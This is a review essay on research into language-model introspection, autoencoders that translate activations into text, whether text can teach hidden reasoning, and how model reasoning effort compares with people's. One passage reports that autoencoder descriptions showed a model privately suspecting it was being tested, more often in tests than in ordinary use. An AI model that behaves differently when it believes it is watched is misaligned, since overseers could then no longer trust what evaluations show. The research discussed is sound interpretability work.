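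Training can also suppress such reports. Macar and colleagues suspect that training models to refuse certain requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts at all. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations that produces refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. People in choice-blindness experiments sometimes notice a swap and say nothing, and a model can likewise answer no when its activations contain evidence for yes, so counting reports underestimates how much information the person or model has.

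### Whether detecting a change is introspection

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests privileged access but doubt that it shows introspection in a strong sense. For that, they also require the model to represent something about its own representations. Everything a model does depends on its activations, including classifying a film review as favourable, and nobody would call that introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, and it would be accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting way.

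To find out what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they didn't inject a concept, but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the usual test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers let the models answer that the prompt had been manipulated, neither could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. The models seem to be sensitive to anything irregular.

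This is strong evidence that the models do not know where a disturbance came from, but weaker evidence that they know nothing about their own states. A dizzy passenger may not know whether the boat or the wine caused her dizziness, but she still knows she is dizzy. Singh and colleagues grant that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source, but they argue that these results can be explained without such monitoring.

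Studies from the autumn of 2026 replaced the yes-or-no question with a harder one. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or at none, and asked the model to say where.

| Model | Named the right place | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
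| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among ten places would be right 10% of the time, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain these results. Random lists of numbers with the same magnitude did not produce them, so the models were not simply reacting to the size of the disturbance. But the researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best, and accuracy varied with the labels for the places. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama gave false alarms in 87% of trials without an injection.

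Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. One group influences whether the model reports a place, and the other helps select which place it reports. When the researchers took the first group's activity from one run and the second group's from another, with the injection in a different place, the model usually named the place from the second group's run. They argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the change causes the report and does not translate directly into an answer.

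Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tested how hard such a task is in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026). They altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple probe to identify it from the activations at the point where the model would answer. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before the model had any training, when its weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, which is better than chance.

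The location of the disturbance is therefore easy to read from the activations, and a model can report it without a general ability to inspect its own workings. A carried digit or a reason for a choice may be much harder to read. The results also depended on where the researchers intervened. The finished model found only 37.7% of the altered sentences when they made the change at layer 6 instead of the first layer. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success in locating a disturbance is little evidence of whether a model could explain its reasoning, but they do not conclude that models cannot introspect.

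### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also train a separate model to put the activations into words, so that the result does not depend on what the original model tends to output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, does this with two modified copies of the model being studied. The first copy writes a short description of the activations from a single token at one layer, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to close reconstructions.

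The researchers measure success by the share of variation recovered:

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activations)

If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the share is 0.7. The systems the researchers evaluated reached between 0.6 and 0.8. This measure doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, and then penalise large departures from that style.

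Some descriptions led to discoveries that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time, this change kept the second line from ending in "rabbit".

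The descriptions also contain many false details, such as a king's name when the passage mentions only his dynasty. According to Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, cited in the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for repeated themes and confirming them with other methods.

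Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think there is a more basic problem than false details. A description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without saying what the activation does. In one of their examples, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to identify the state, the second half can be false without making the reconstruction worse. Testing the second half requires more than reconstruction, such as changing the activation and watching what the model does next, as in the rabbit experiment.

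*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows experimentally that good reconstruction does not guarantee true descriptions. It compares two systems trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained in the usual way, and the other started from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The second recovered 0.68 of the variation, almost as much as the 0.70 of the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the first system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training for reconstruction. Both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to recover much of the activation. The claims made by Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 are far more plausible, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how often its descriptions are wrong.

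A false claim about what a model is thinking is harder to catch than a false claim about the text, which anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of a model suspecting that it was being tested, although the model had written nothing of the kind. Such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activation reflected only that the prompt sounded artificial.

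## Whether text alone can teach the reasoning behind it

In pretraining, a language model learns from what people wrote, and people write down only part of the thinking that led to it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24, for example, may write only 408. A learner that sees only such text might pick up how people sound when they reason without learning the process they used. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something like this when its explanation of a sum described carrying a 1, although it had reached the right answer by a different process.

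How serious this is depends on what the text leaves out. A writer may have skipped a step, which a learner could perhaps work out from the surrounding text. She may have used a process that she can't report, in which case the learner could perhaps find another process that does the same job. Or she may know something that can hardly be put into words, such as how hard to push a door that sticks, and it is less clear how a learner would get that from text.

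### What words leave out

In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun argue that language compresses information and that a learner cannot recover the lost information by reading more text. Words describe separate objects, their properties and their relations well, but they are bad at describing irregular shapes, movement or the workings of a complicated machine. Reading a score is different from hearing the music, and both are different from being able to play it. People can communicate in few words because they share a nonverbal understanding of the world, which lets a listener work out whether "the box was in the pen" refers to a writing instrument or a playpen. Browning and LeCun compare a model's knowledge to a mirror, which can reflect almost anything but is only a centimetre thick.

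Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote in 2022 that a model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that it could retain only about a paragraph of text. Neither is true of current models. They also conceded that a system that has to predict the answers to puzzles must acquire some real skill at them, because a puzzle has few right answers and countless wrong ones. They thought such skills would remain shallow, and LeCun has not changed his mind. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers such systems a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", which predict what will happen in an environment.

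LeCun's second argument is about reasoning itself. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that solving a new problem takes search, in which a system proposes solutions and checks them. A pure language model only produces one word after another. Some systems have a model write many candidate answers and a second network pick the best, which LeCun considers a primitive kind of search. He thinks search should use abstract representations instead of sentences, as he believes it does in people. The two men with aphasia who worked out rules for lists of numbers lend some support to his view of people, but they do not show that searching in sentences fails. A model that tries one approach in its chain of thought, finds a mistake and starts again is also searching, at least when the text affects what it does next.

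Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is more concerned with what corrects the learner. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he objects that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen. LeCun describes infants of about eight months who repeatedly throw their toys off a highchair and watch them fall. An infant who expects a toy to float can learn otherwise by watching it fall, while a model in pretraining is corrected only by comparison with what somebody wrote.

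Text gives a model some indirect feedback from the world, because people often write down what happened. A laboratory report describes a procedure and then its result, so training on the report corrects a model that predicts the wrong result. But the model cannot choose what to test, as a child can when dropping a toy, and people don't write down most of what happens.

Text also contains people's mistakes. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) points out that a system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and could have corrected this only by testing its ideas against the world. The same applies to what people write about their own minds, so a model trained on the explanations of Nisbett and Wilson's students would learn that people choose Tide because they like the box.

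### A sum that nobody wrote down

The main reply to these objections is that predicting text well can require computing what the text skips. Suppose that a model in training has read all of this line except the speed:

"The train covers 84 km in 1.2 hours, so its speed is 70 km/h."

The writer has not shown the division. A model that has learned only that trains in textbooks travel at round speeds might give 70 a probability of 5%, for a penalty (−ln *p*) of 3.0. A model that divides 84 by 1.2 might give it 95%, for a penalty of 0.05. Training changes the weights to lower the penalty, so it favours weights that do the division. The model could memorise this line instead, but whole distances up to 500 km and times up to ten hours in steps of a tenth give 50,000 such lines, and a general method takes up much less room in the weights than memorising them all.

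The model could use a general method other than dividing 84 by 1.2. It could first turn 1.2 hours into 72 minutes, try likely speeds until it found that 70 × 1.2 is 84, or combine a rough estimate with a rule about the last digit, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds. All of these methods give 70. The writer may not have divided either. Someone who wants an exercise with a tidy answer picks 70 and 1.2 and multiplies them to get 84. A model can therefore learn to divide from a line whose writer only multiplied, in which case the reasoning it uses to fill the gap in the text is different from the writer's.

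In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) bases a general argument on this kind of asymmetry. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. That text probably includes a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying, but predicting it means factoring the product, which is far harder. Similarly, researchers can run an experiment before writing the results section of a paper, but a predictor has to know how the experiment would turn out. The model also has to predict which mistakes people will make, which takes more than being equally prone to them.

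Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". Because the task also differs from the one people face, he would be surprised if models solved it by thinking as people do. His argument is a reply to the worry that models learn only the surface of reasoning, but it doesn't support the hope that they learn to reason as people do.

The argument is about what training rewards, not what a model achieves. Yudkowsky grants that no GPT will factor large numbers this way, and a model that can't do so keeps being penalized. The same is true of any skipped step that is too long for one forward pass. Readers who replied to the post also disputed its comparison with being human, since people have not reached the top score at being human.

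A low average penalty does not show that a model has learned any particular hidden step. Suppose the line about the train is in a 1,000-token passage with an average penalty of 2.000. Learning to divide lowers the penalty on one token by 2.95, which lowers the average to 1.997. The model could gain as much by predicting each of 50 commas slightly better. A researcher has to test the model on new distances and times to find out whether it can divide, and look at its activations to find out how. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* warns against confusing what a model is trained to do with how it does it, and adds that people are also predictors in a sense, since brains predict what the senses will deliver next.

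### Why leaving things out can help

Like LeCun, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) notes that language leaves out a lot of detail, but he sees this as an advantage. In *Language and Thought*, he argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language can reason across many subjects, and that language makes this possible by reducing what they have to compute. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a poor-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's jacket and how the lock broke, but someone working out how the owner will get home has to ignore nearly all of it. A system that predicts the next word also has far fewer possibilities to consider than one that predicts the next frame.

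LeCun agrees with part of this. He told Manyika that predicting text works because the number of possible words is finite, and that predicting video pixel by pixel fails because most of the detail is unpredictable. He proposes a system that learns an abstract description of the world and makes its predictions in terms of that description, just as the law relating the pressure and temperature of a gas leaves out individual molecules. But language is already an abstract description of the world, which people have developed over a very long time. The disagreement is over whether language is good enough, or whether a machine has to find its own abstractions for things that people rarely need to talk about.

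As evidence, Rothschild compares kinds of AI. Systems that play video games need hundreds of hours of practice on each new game, while a person soon finds a sensible way to play. In 2024 the most impressive video generator, OpenAI's Sora, relied on a language model. Rothschild says he would be proved wrong if, for example, a system with no training on language could continue videos in ways that showed a good grasp of causes and people's aims. In a note added in 2026, he says newer systems trained on video would call for discussion but would not change the basic argument.

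The comparison does not separate the form of language from its content. Text is full of conclusions that people have reached on every subject they care about. A model may reason broadly because people did much of the reasoning first, rather than because sentences are easy to compute with. Rothschild also counts any system that reliably draws sensible conclusions as reasoning, and sets aside whether it has human mental states. His result is therefore about what language lets a system do. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, calls language "a singular tool for human thinking" but proposes combining it with probabilistic programs, which represent possible states of the world and how likely they are.

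### Training models to fill the gaps

Pretraining only encourages a model to compute hidden steps. In 2024 Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained one to write them out, using a method they called Quiet-STaR. After each token of ordinary web text, the model wrote a short thought and then predicted the words that came next. The researchers rewarded thoughts that made those words more probable. In the line about the train, "84 over 1.2" would earn a reward if the model wrote it just before the speed. The model, a version of Mistral 7B, went from 5.9% to 10.9% on school arithmetic problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions, without being trained on either. These scores are very low by present standards, but the gains are evidence that ordinary text contains enough information to reward helpful steps that nobody wrote down.

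Yangjun Ruan and colleagues went further in 2025. They treated a text as the short outcome of a longer train of thought, and had a language model write the thoughts that might lie behind it. The idea is that

P(text) = the sum, over all possible thoughts, of P(thought) × P(text, given the thought).

A good guess is therefore a thought that is plausible in itself and makes the text likely. Ruan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematical text and thoughts written by GPT-4o mini. The small model scored 25.4% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text. Some of the gain must come from what GPT-4o mini already knew, but the small model also improved over at least three rounds of training on thoughts it had written itself.

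This resembles Cushman's account of rationalisation. The woman gained a useful belief about snakes from a false explanation of her recoil, and a model can similarly learn useful mathematics from thoughts the writer never had. Neither Quiet-STaR nor the method of Ruan and colleagues rewards a model for finding the writer's actual thoughts, which nobody recorded.

A reconstructed thought could also teach the wrong lesson, because whoever reconstructs it already knows the outcome. Developers often have questions and good answers but no reasoning to connect them, so they ask a model to write some. This model can see the answer, but the model that learns from its text will have to reason without it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how such training affected Qwen3-8B's results on the 2025 AIME,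 a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The model solved 70.0% of the problems before training on reasoning written backwards from known answers, and 33.3% afterwards.

To measure how far the writing model relied on the answer, Peng and colleagues compared its uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view. The more the answer reduced its uncertainty, the more it must have influenced the text. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced how many of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but it raised the model's reliance on the answer from 47.5 to 52.5 on the researchers' scale. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear more after being told not to. The comparison is only a suggestion, since they did not check the model's activations for signs that it was monitoring for the answer it had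 been told to withhold. Reliance fell to about 33 when the model first drafted a plan of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then wrote reasoning that followed it.

Qwen's mathematics score halved after it learned from rationalisations, but much of the drop probably has another cause. Qwen3-8B did worse on the AIME after every version of the training, scoring 44.2% even with the best one, and Peng and colleagues say that their data contained nothing comparable to competition mathematics. In a smaller comparison on open-ended requests, training on reasoning written forwards, without the answer, gave a score of 45.2, and training on reasoning written backwards from the answer gave 44.0. The best version of the planning method, which also starts from the answer, gave 55.1. Text written by someone who knows the answer can therefore be good teaching material. This matters for pretraining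 too, because people who write textbook solutions and proofs usually know the conclusion before they start writing.

### Learning from reward instead of words

The phrase "trained on text" now covers models that learn in several ways, and these differ in what corrects the model.

| What the model learns from | What corrects it | What it could learn that nobody wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The word that a person wrote next | Steps that make the next word easier to predict |
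| An automatic checker | Whether an answer, program or proof passes | Any method that passes |
| Images and video | What the picture shows | Shapes, positions and movements |
| Tools | What a program or device returns | The results of its own actions |

Developers combine these sources in their leading models, so neither the successes nor the failures of those models show what text alone can teach.

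The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much a checker can improve a model that gets no examples of how to reason. In January 2025 it described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a model that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to recheck its work. It also mixed languages, as one might expect when no reward depended on readability. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's conclusion that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

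"Autonomously" is too strong if the strategies were already there. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, the same reward training on Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a varying target number. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its results, give up failing attempts, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, as the woman did when she said "need a six". Llama seldom did. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these behaviours, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Further pretraining on mathematical text that emphasised the behaviours had a similar effect.

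Two other studies from that year support this. Zichen Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's starting model wrote remarks about rechecking its work before any reward training. Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, and found that those without reward training solved at least as many problems as those with it. This suggests that reward training mainly made rare successes common. But one success in hundreds of attempts is a low standard, since a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Such a model is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, so raising 2% to 90% is a large improvement even if the training adds no new method.

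These experiments weaken the original worry in one respect. Besides finished results, text includes lessons, forum posts and drafts in which people go wrong, notice it and start again. A model can learn these habits well enough for a checker to strengthen them. But the habits are the part of reasoning that people can report. A model that has learned to write "need a six" still has to find six and four by some process of its own.

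Training on reward can also teach a model to reason differently from people. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, checked by a program. According to Silver and Sutton, it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. They think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect systems that learn from results to find better ones. If so, a model's success under this kind of training is weak evidence that it has learned the reasoning behind human text, because it may have found a better way to reason.

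Some abilities aren't described in any text and have no checker to reward them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to work out how to do the task themselves before they could write artificial training data for it. He and Sutton want machines to learn such things by trying them, and to keep learning afterwards. Sutton complains that a language model's weights never change while people are using it, so nothing that happens in a conversation can correct them.

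### The mathematical results of 2026

Models have gone furthest beyond their training text in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the main results of 2026. In May AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which set off a dispute over how much human mathematicians had contributed. Hundreds of solutions to other open questions followed in October. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in the programming language Lean, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library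 confirmed it the next day.

These results establish that Claude is competent at mathematics. If it had learned only to imitate the style of mathematical reasoning, it would have written something that looked like a proof, and Lean, which checks every inference, would have rejected it. Claude also could not have memorized the proof, because nobody had published one. A system that can do this has more than a shallow understanding of mathematics, however it acquired that understanding.

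We can learn much less about the process from the results. De Toffoli and Duede point out that a computer can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it. Such a proof lists the inferences that lead from the axioms to the theorem, but it doesn't show how Claude found them or what it tried first. Even the list is hard to follow in this case, because Alpöge released millions of lines of code and no paper for people to read. He gave the length as 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary.

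It is also unclear how much of the achievement came from text. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and its library, mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. Marcus is right that this was not learning from text alone, but mathlib is itself text, and unusually complete. Ordinary writers can leave out the division in the line about the train, whereas Lean accepts a proof only if it can fill every gap the writer leaves. Mathlib still omits why its contributors tried one approach and not another.

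Claude may therefore have learned from human text which inferences are valid, from Lean which of its attempts worked, and from Alpöge which attempts were worth making. The finished proof does not show how much each contributed. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model several times, leaving out a different source each time, and then give each version the same problem with and without the mathematician. This would be very expensive with a leading model, but researchers could do it with small models and easier theorems.

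LeCun and Sutton could accept all these results without giving up their main objection. LeCun told Manyika that a system can check its own proofs and programs, but a person has to judge most other answers. Sutton told Patel that in mathematics we can compute the consequences of an assumption, but we have to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. A proof about prime numbers is therefore poor evidence that a model could learn from text how hard to push a sticking door.

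## How far models' reasoning resembles people's

A model that proves theorems may still work very differently from a mathematician. Researchers have compared models with people on their answers, their mistakes, the effort they use and the steps they go through, but a match on one of these does not establish a match on another.

Matching answers are the weakest evidence that models reason as people do. Any correct method of multiplying 17 by 24 gives 408, so a child, a pocket calculator and a language model can all get that answer in different ways.

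Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. People do better on Wason's card task when the rule is familiar, such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, than when it is arbitrary. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports the same advantage for three models, including GPT-3.5. But two of the larger models beat chance even with arbitrary rules, while people did not, even when they answered slowly. Such matches may also be temporary. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that intuitive errors like people's appeared as models grew and then disappeared in ChatGPT.

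Two different processes can also produce the same mistake. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 when adding 36 and 59 gets 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which combines a rough total with a rule for the last digit, would also get 85 if its rough total were too low. We could tell the two processes apart only from a longer series of mistakes, because a forgotten carry always makes the total too small, while a bad estimate can make it too small or too large.

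### The length of the text and the time people take

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared the effort people and models put into seven types of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations between things, judging causes in short stories, and the ARC challenge. ARC requires inferring how one coloured grid becomes another and applying the same change to a new grid. They timed people to the millisecond but counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, because the time a model takes depends largely on its hardware. The McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic required the least effort from both people and models, and ARC the most.

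Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correlates with people's solution times, at an average of 0.57 among problems of the same type and 0.97 across types. Within a type, then, length accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people took. The correlation across types is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only seven averages, which run from quick sums to difficult grid puzzles. Almost any measure that rises with difficulty would correlate strongly with solution times over that range.

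A longer problem takes people more time to read and might also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checked for this effect in problems that ask for the best explanation of something. Problem length correlated at 0.67 with how long people took. After the researchers controlled for length, the link between people's times and the reasoning length of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was still highly significant. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends the comparison to dilemmas about which online content to remove.

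The match doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people's and models' effort on 50 items made from invented words. One model, o4-mini, wrote more about the items that took people longer, but the researchers found no general correspondence. People's responses to an invented word depend partly on patterns within the word, and the models showed little sensitivity to these patterns.

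### Whether the extra words do extra work

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that longer text means more reasoning. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on six of the seven tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. People also took longer to add two-digit numbers than single digits, but the model wrote about as much for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn from examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, and simply reproduce that pattern.

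Longer reasoning did not improve accuracy, but this is weak evidence, since extra time on an easy sum wouldn't make a person more accurate either. Removing the written reasoning is a better test, because if a model does as well without it, the length of the reasoning cannot measure work the model needed to do in writing. De Varda and colleagues replied that the written reasoning is linked to accuracy and reflects how complex a problem is.

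Hu and Wang looked more closely at arithmetic, using GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version. They compared addition with subtraction, problems with and without a carry, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones. They made each comparison in both models, with the problems in digits and in words, and at three effort settings. The models wrote more for the harder problems in 47 of the 48 resulting comparisons. Carrying slowed people significantly when the problems were in digits but not in words, and the length of the larger model's text followed the same pattern. A general tendency to write more about anything that looks hard would not easily produce this pattern.

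Hu and Wang also found that the correlation with people's times hardly changed when they raised or lowered the effort setting, and concluded that the match is a stable result of training. This part of their argument is weak because the setting had almost no effect on how much the models wrote about arithmetic, and Hu and Wang acknowledge that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting does not change how much the models write.

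Earlier work by Hu and other colleagues is better evidence against Vankov's explanation. They examined smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning texts of models that had been trained with rewards. The smaller models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the match with people, the smaller models should have matched people about as well as the models they imitated.

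Models also allocate effort strangely when problems are combined. A person would presumably need about as long to solve two unrelated problems together as to solve them separately. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which researchers joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems into compound questions. Most of the ten models wrote more on harder single tasks, but no model's effort on the pairs matched the sum of its effort on the two parts.

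### Why equal effort does not show equal method

The psychologist Dujmović objected to the comparison because two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. In Dujmović's example, a bird and a car both take longer to cover a longer distance, but that doesn't show that they move in the same way.

The trail of numbered boxes shows how strong a correlation two different methods can produce. The woman follows the trail by opening one box at a time, so she needs a step for every move. The doubling shortcut builds a table instead of following the trail, and it needs only ten rounds for 1,024 moves. For the ten trails of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 moves, the correlation between her steps and the shortcut's rounds is 0.95 when both are put on a logarithmic scale, as in these studies.

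Even the match on carrying could arise without a shared internal method. A carry adds a step to the method schools teach for sums, so a model that writes out that method writes more, however it computes the answer internally, and people who use the method take longer.

De Varda and colleagues make a more limited claim, which the evidence supports better. They say models and people are alike in how much work a problem takes, not in the steps they use to solve it. They also point out that models' reasoning often contains errors or nonsense before a correct answer, and they think the real computation probably doesn't happen in language. If so, the length of a model's written reasoning could track human effort even if its content didn't describe how the model reached the answer.

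A correlation across problems also doesn't show how a solver works through any single problem. Two solvers may both spend longer on hard problems, but one may use the time to try new approaches while the other repeats a failed approach.

### Tasks on which reasoning in words does harm

If people and models use words in similar ways, words might also hinder them on the same tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six tasks on which psychologists had reported that people do worse when they deliberate or put things into words. They included the hidden rules for letter strings and the recognition of faces. The researchers then compared models that answered at once with models that reasoned in writing first. These are the results for GPT-4o:

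| Task | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letter strings follow hidden rules | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognising a face | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels with exceptions to a simple rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a contradiction (one of three sets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four flats, when they differ most | 80% | 87% |

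Written reasoning hurt performance on the first three tasks in most or all of the models, and had mixed or negligible effects on the other three. The choice of tasks seems to have helped Liu and colleagues find the harm. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written reasoning, and no sample showed as large an average loss as their six tasks.

In the most revealing task, the labels task, the model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group correctly for eight of the ten, while the number plate identified each vehicle individually. GPT-4o soon got all ten right when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, the score the simple rule would give. People who had to explain the groups also tended to look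 for a general rule and learned more slowly. Written reasoning no longer hurt the models' learning when the researchers told them to match the number plates, so the problem was what they reasoned about.

Liu and colleagues attribute the shared harm to limits that people and models have in common. Language is poor at capturing a face or a complicated pattern of letters, and explaining biases both towards simple rules. The tasks without consistent harm depend on resources that people and models don't share. Models have read a great deal of logic, whereas the people in the contradiction experiment had no training in it. People can imagine tilting a cup, but models probably lack the bodily experience that makes this useful. A model has every fact about the flats in its prompt, while a person has to remember them.

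This account is plausible, and Liu and colleagues expected less harm on these three tasks from the start. But they acknowledge that they changed the tasks to suit models, which could also explain the differences. When choosing flats, people and models may not differ at all, because the large 2015 experiment on unconscious choice found no advantage for people distracted from deliberating. Even when people and models are both harmed on the same task, the cause may not be the same. Describing a robber seems to affect a witness's memory or confidence. The models had all the pictures in front of them, so fading memory can't explain why they did worse.

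All the models tested date from 2024, and the harm from reasoning may differ in size for models of late 2026. It already varied a good deal among those tested. Reasoning lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on faces by only three percentage points, from 97.8% to 94.8%, and did not lower its score on letter strings. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a set of letter strings where GPT-4o scored 94.0% by answering at once. The researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so this comparison is between two different models. A current model might do better simply by switching to the number plates when its rule keeps failing.

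### What the transcripts contain

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared models' reasoning texts with transcripts of people thinking aloud. They listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as keeping one's statements consistent, noticing what one does not know, arranging ideas in a hierarchy, and working backwards from a goal. GPT-4.1 marked where each element occurred in 171,485 texts from 17 models. There were 54 human transcripts, from 18 people.

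Models used a narrower range of elements on open-ended problems, such as designing a policy, than on well-defined ones, such as calculations. Yet using a wide range was more closely associated with success on the open-ended problems. Success is harder to define for those problems, and GPT-4o judged the answers by comparing them with one written by another model.

The direct comparison with people relies on only 30 transcripts that researchers coded by hand. Signs of self-awareness were strongly present in 49% of the human transcripts and 19% of the models', and signs of abstraction in 54% of the human transcripts and 36% of the models'. Kargupta and colleagues conclude that people monitor their thinking and organise it in hierarchies, while models mostly move forward from one step to the next. But the hand-coded transcripts only partly support this conclusion, because the models worked backwards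 from the goal more than people did. In the Game of 24, people also seldom announced a subgoal.

One problem is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A person solved it in 166 tokens. They imagined the board's colours, saw that the missing corners were both black, and noted that each domino covers one white square and one black. White squares therefore outnumber black ones, so the dominoes can't cover them all. DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632 tokens. It listed squares along the diagonal, wrongly assumed that their colours alternate, and later suggested that the corners might be the same colour after all. But on a question about healthcare reform, a person used 2,071 tokens and the model used 747.

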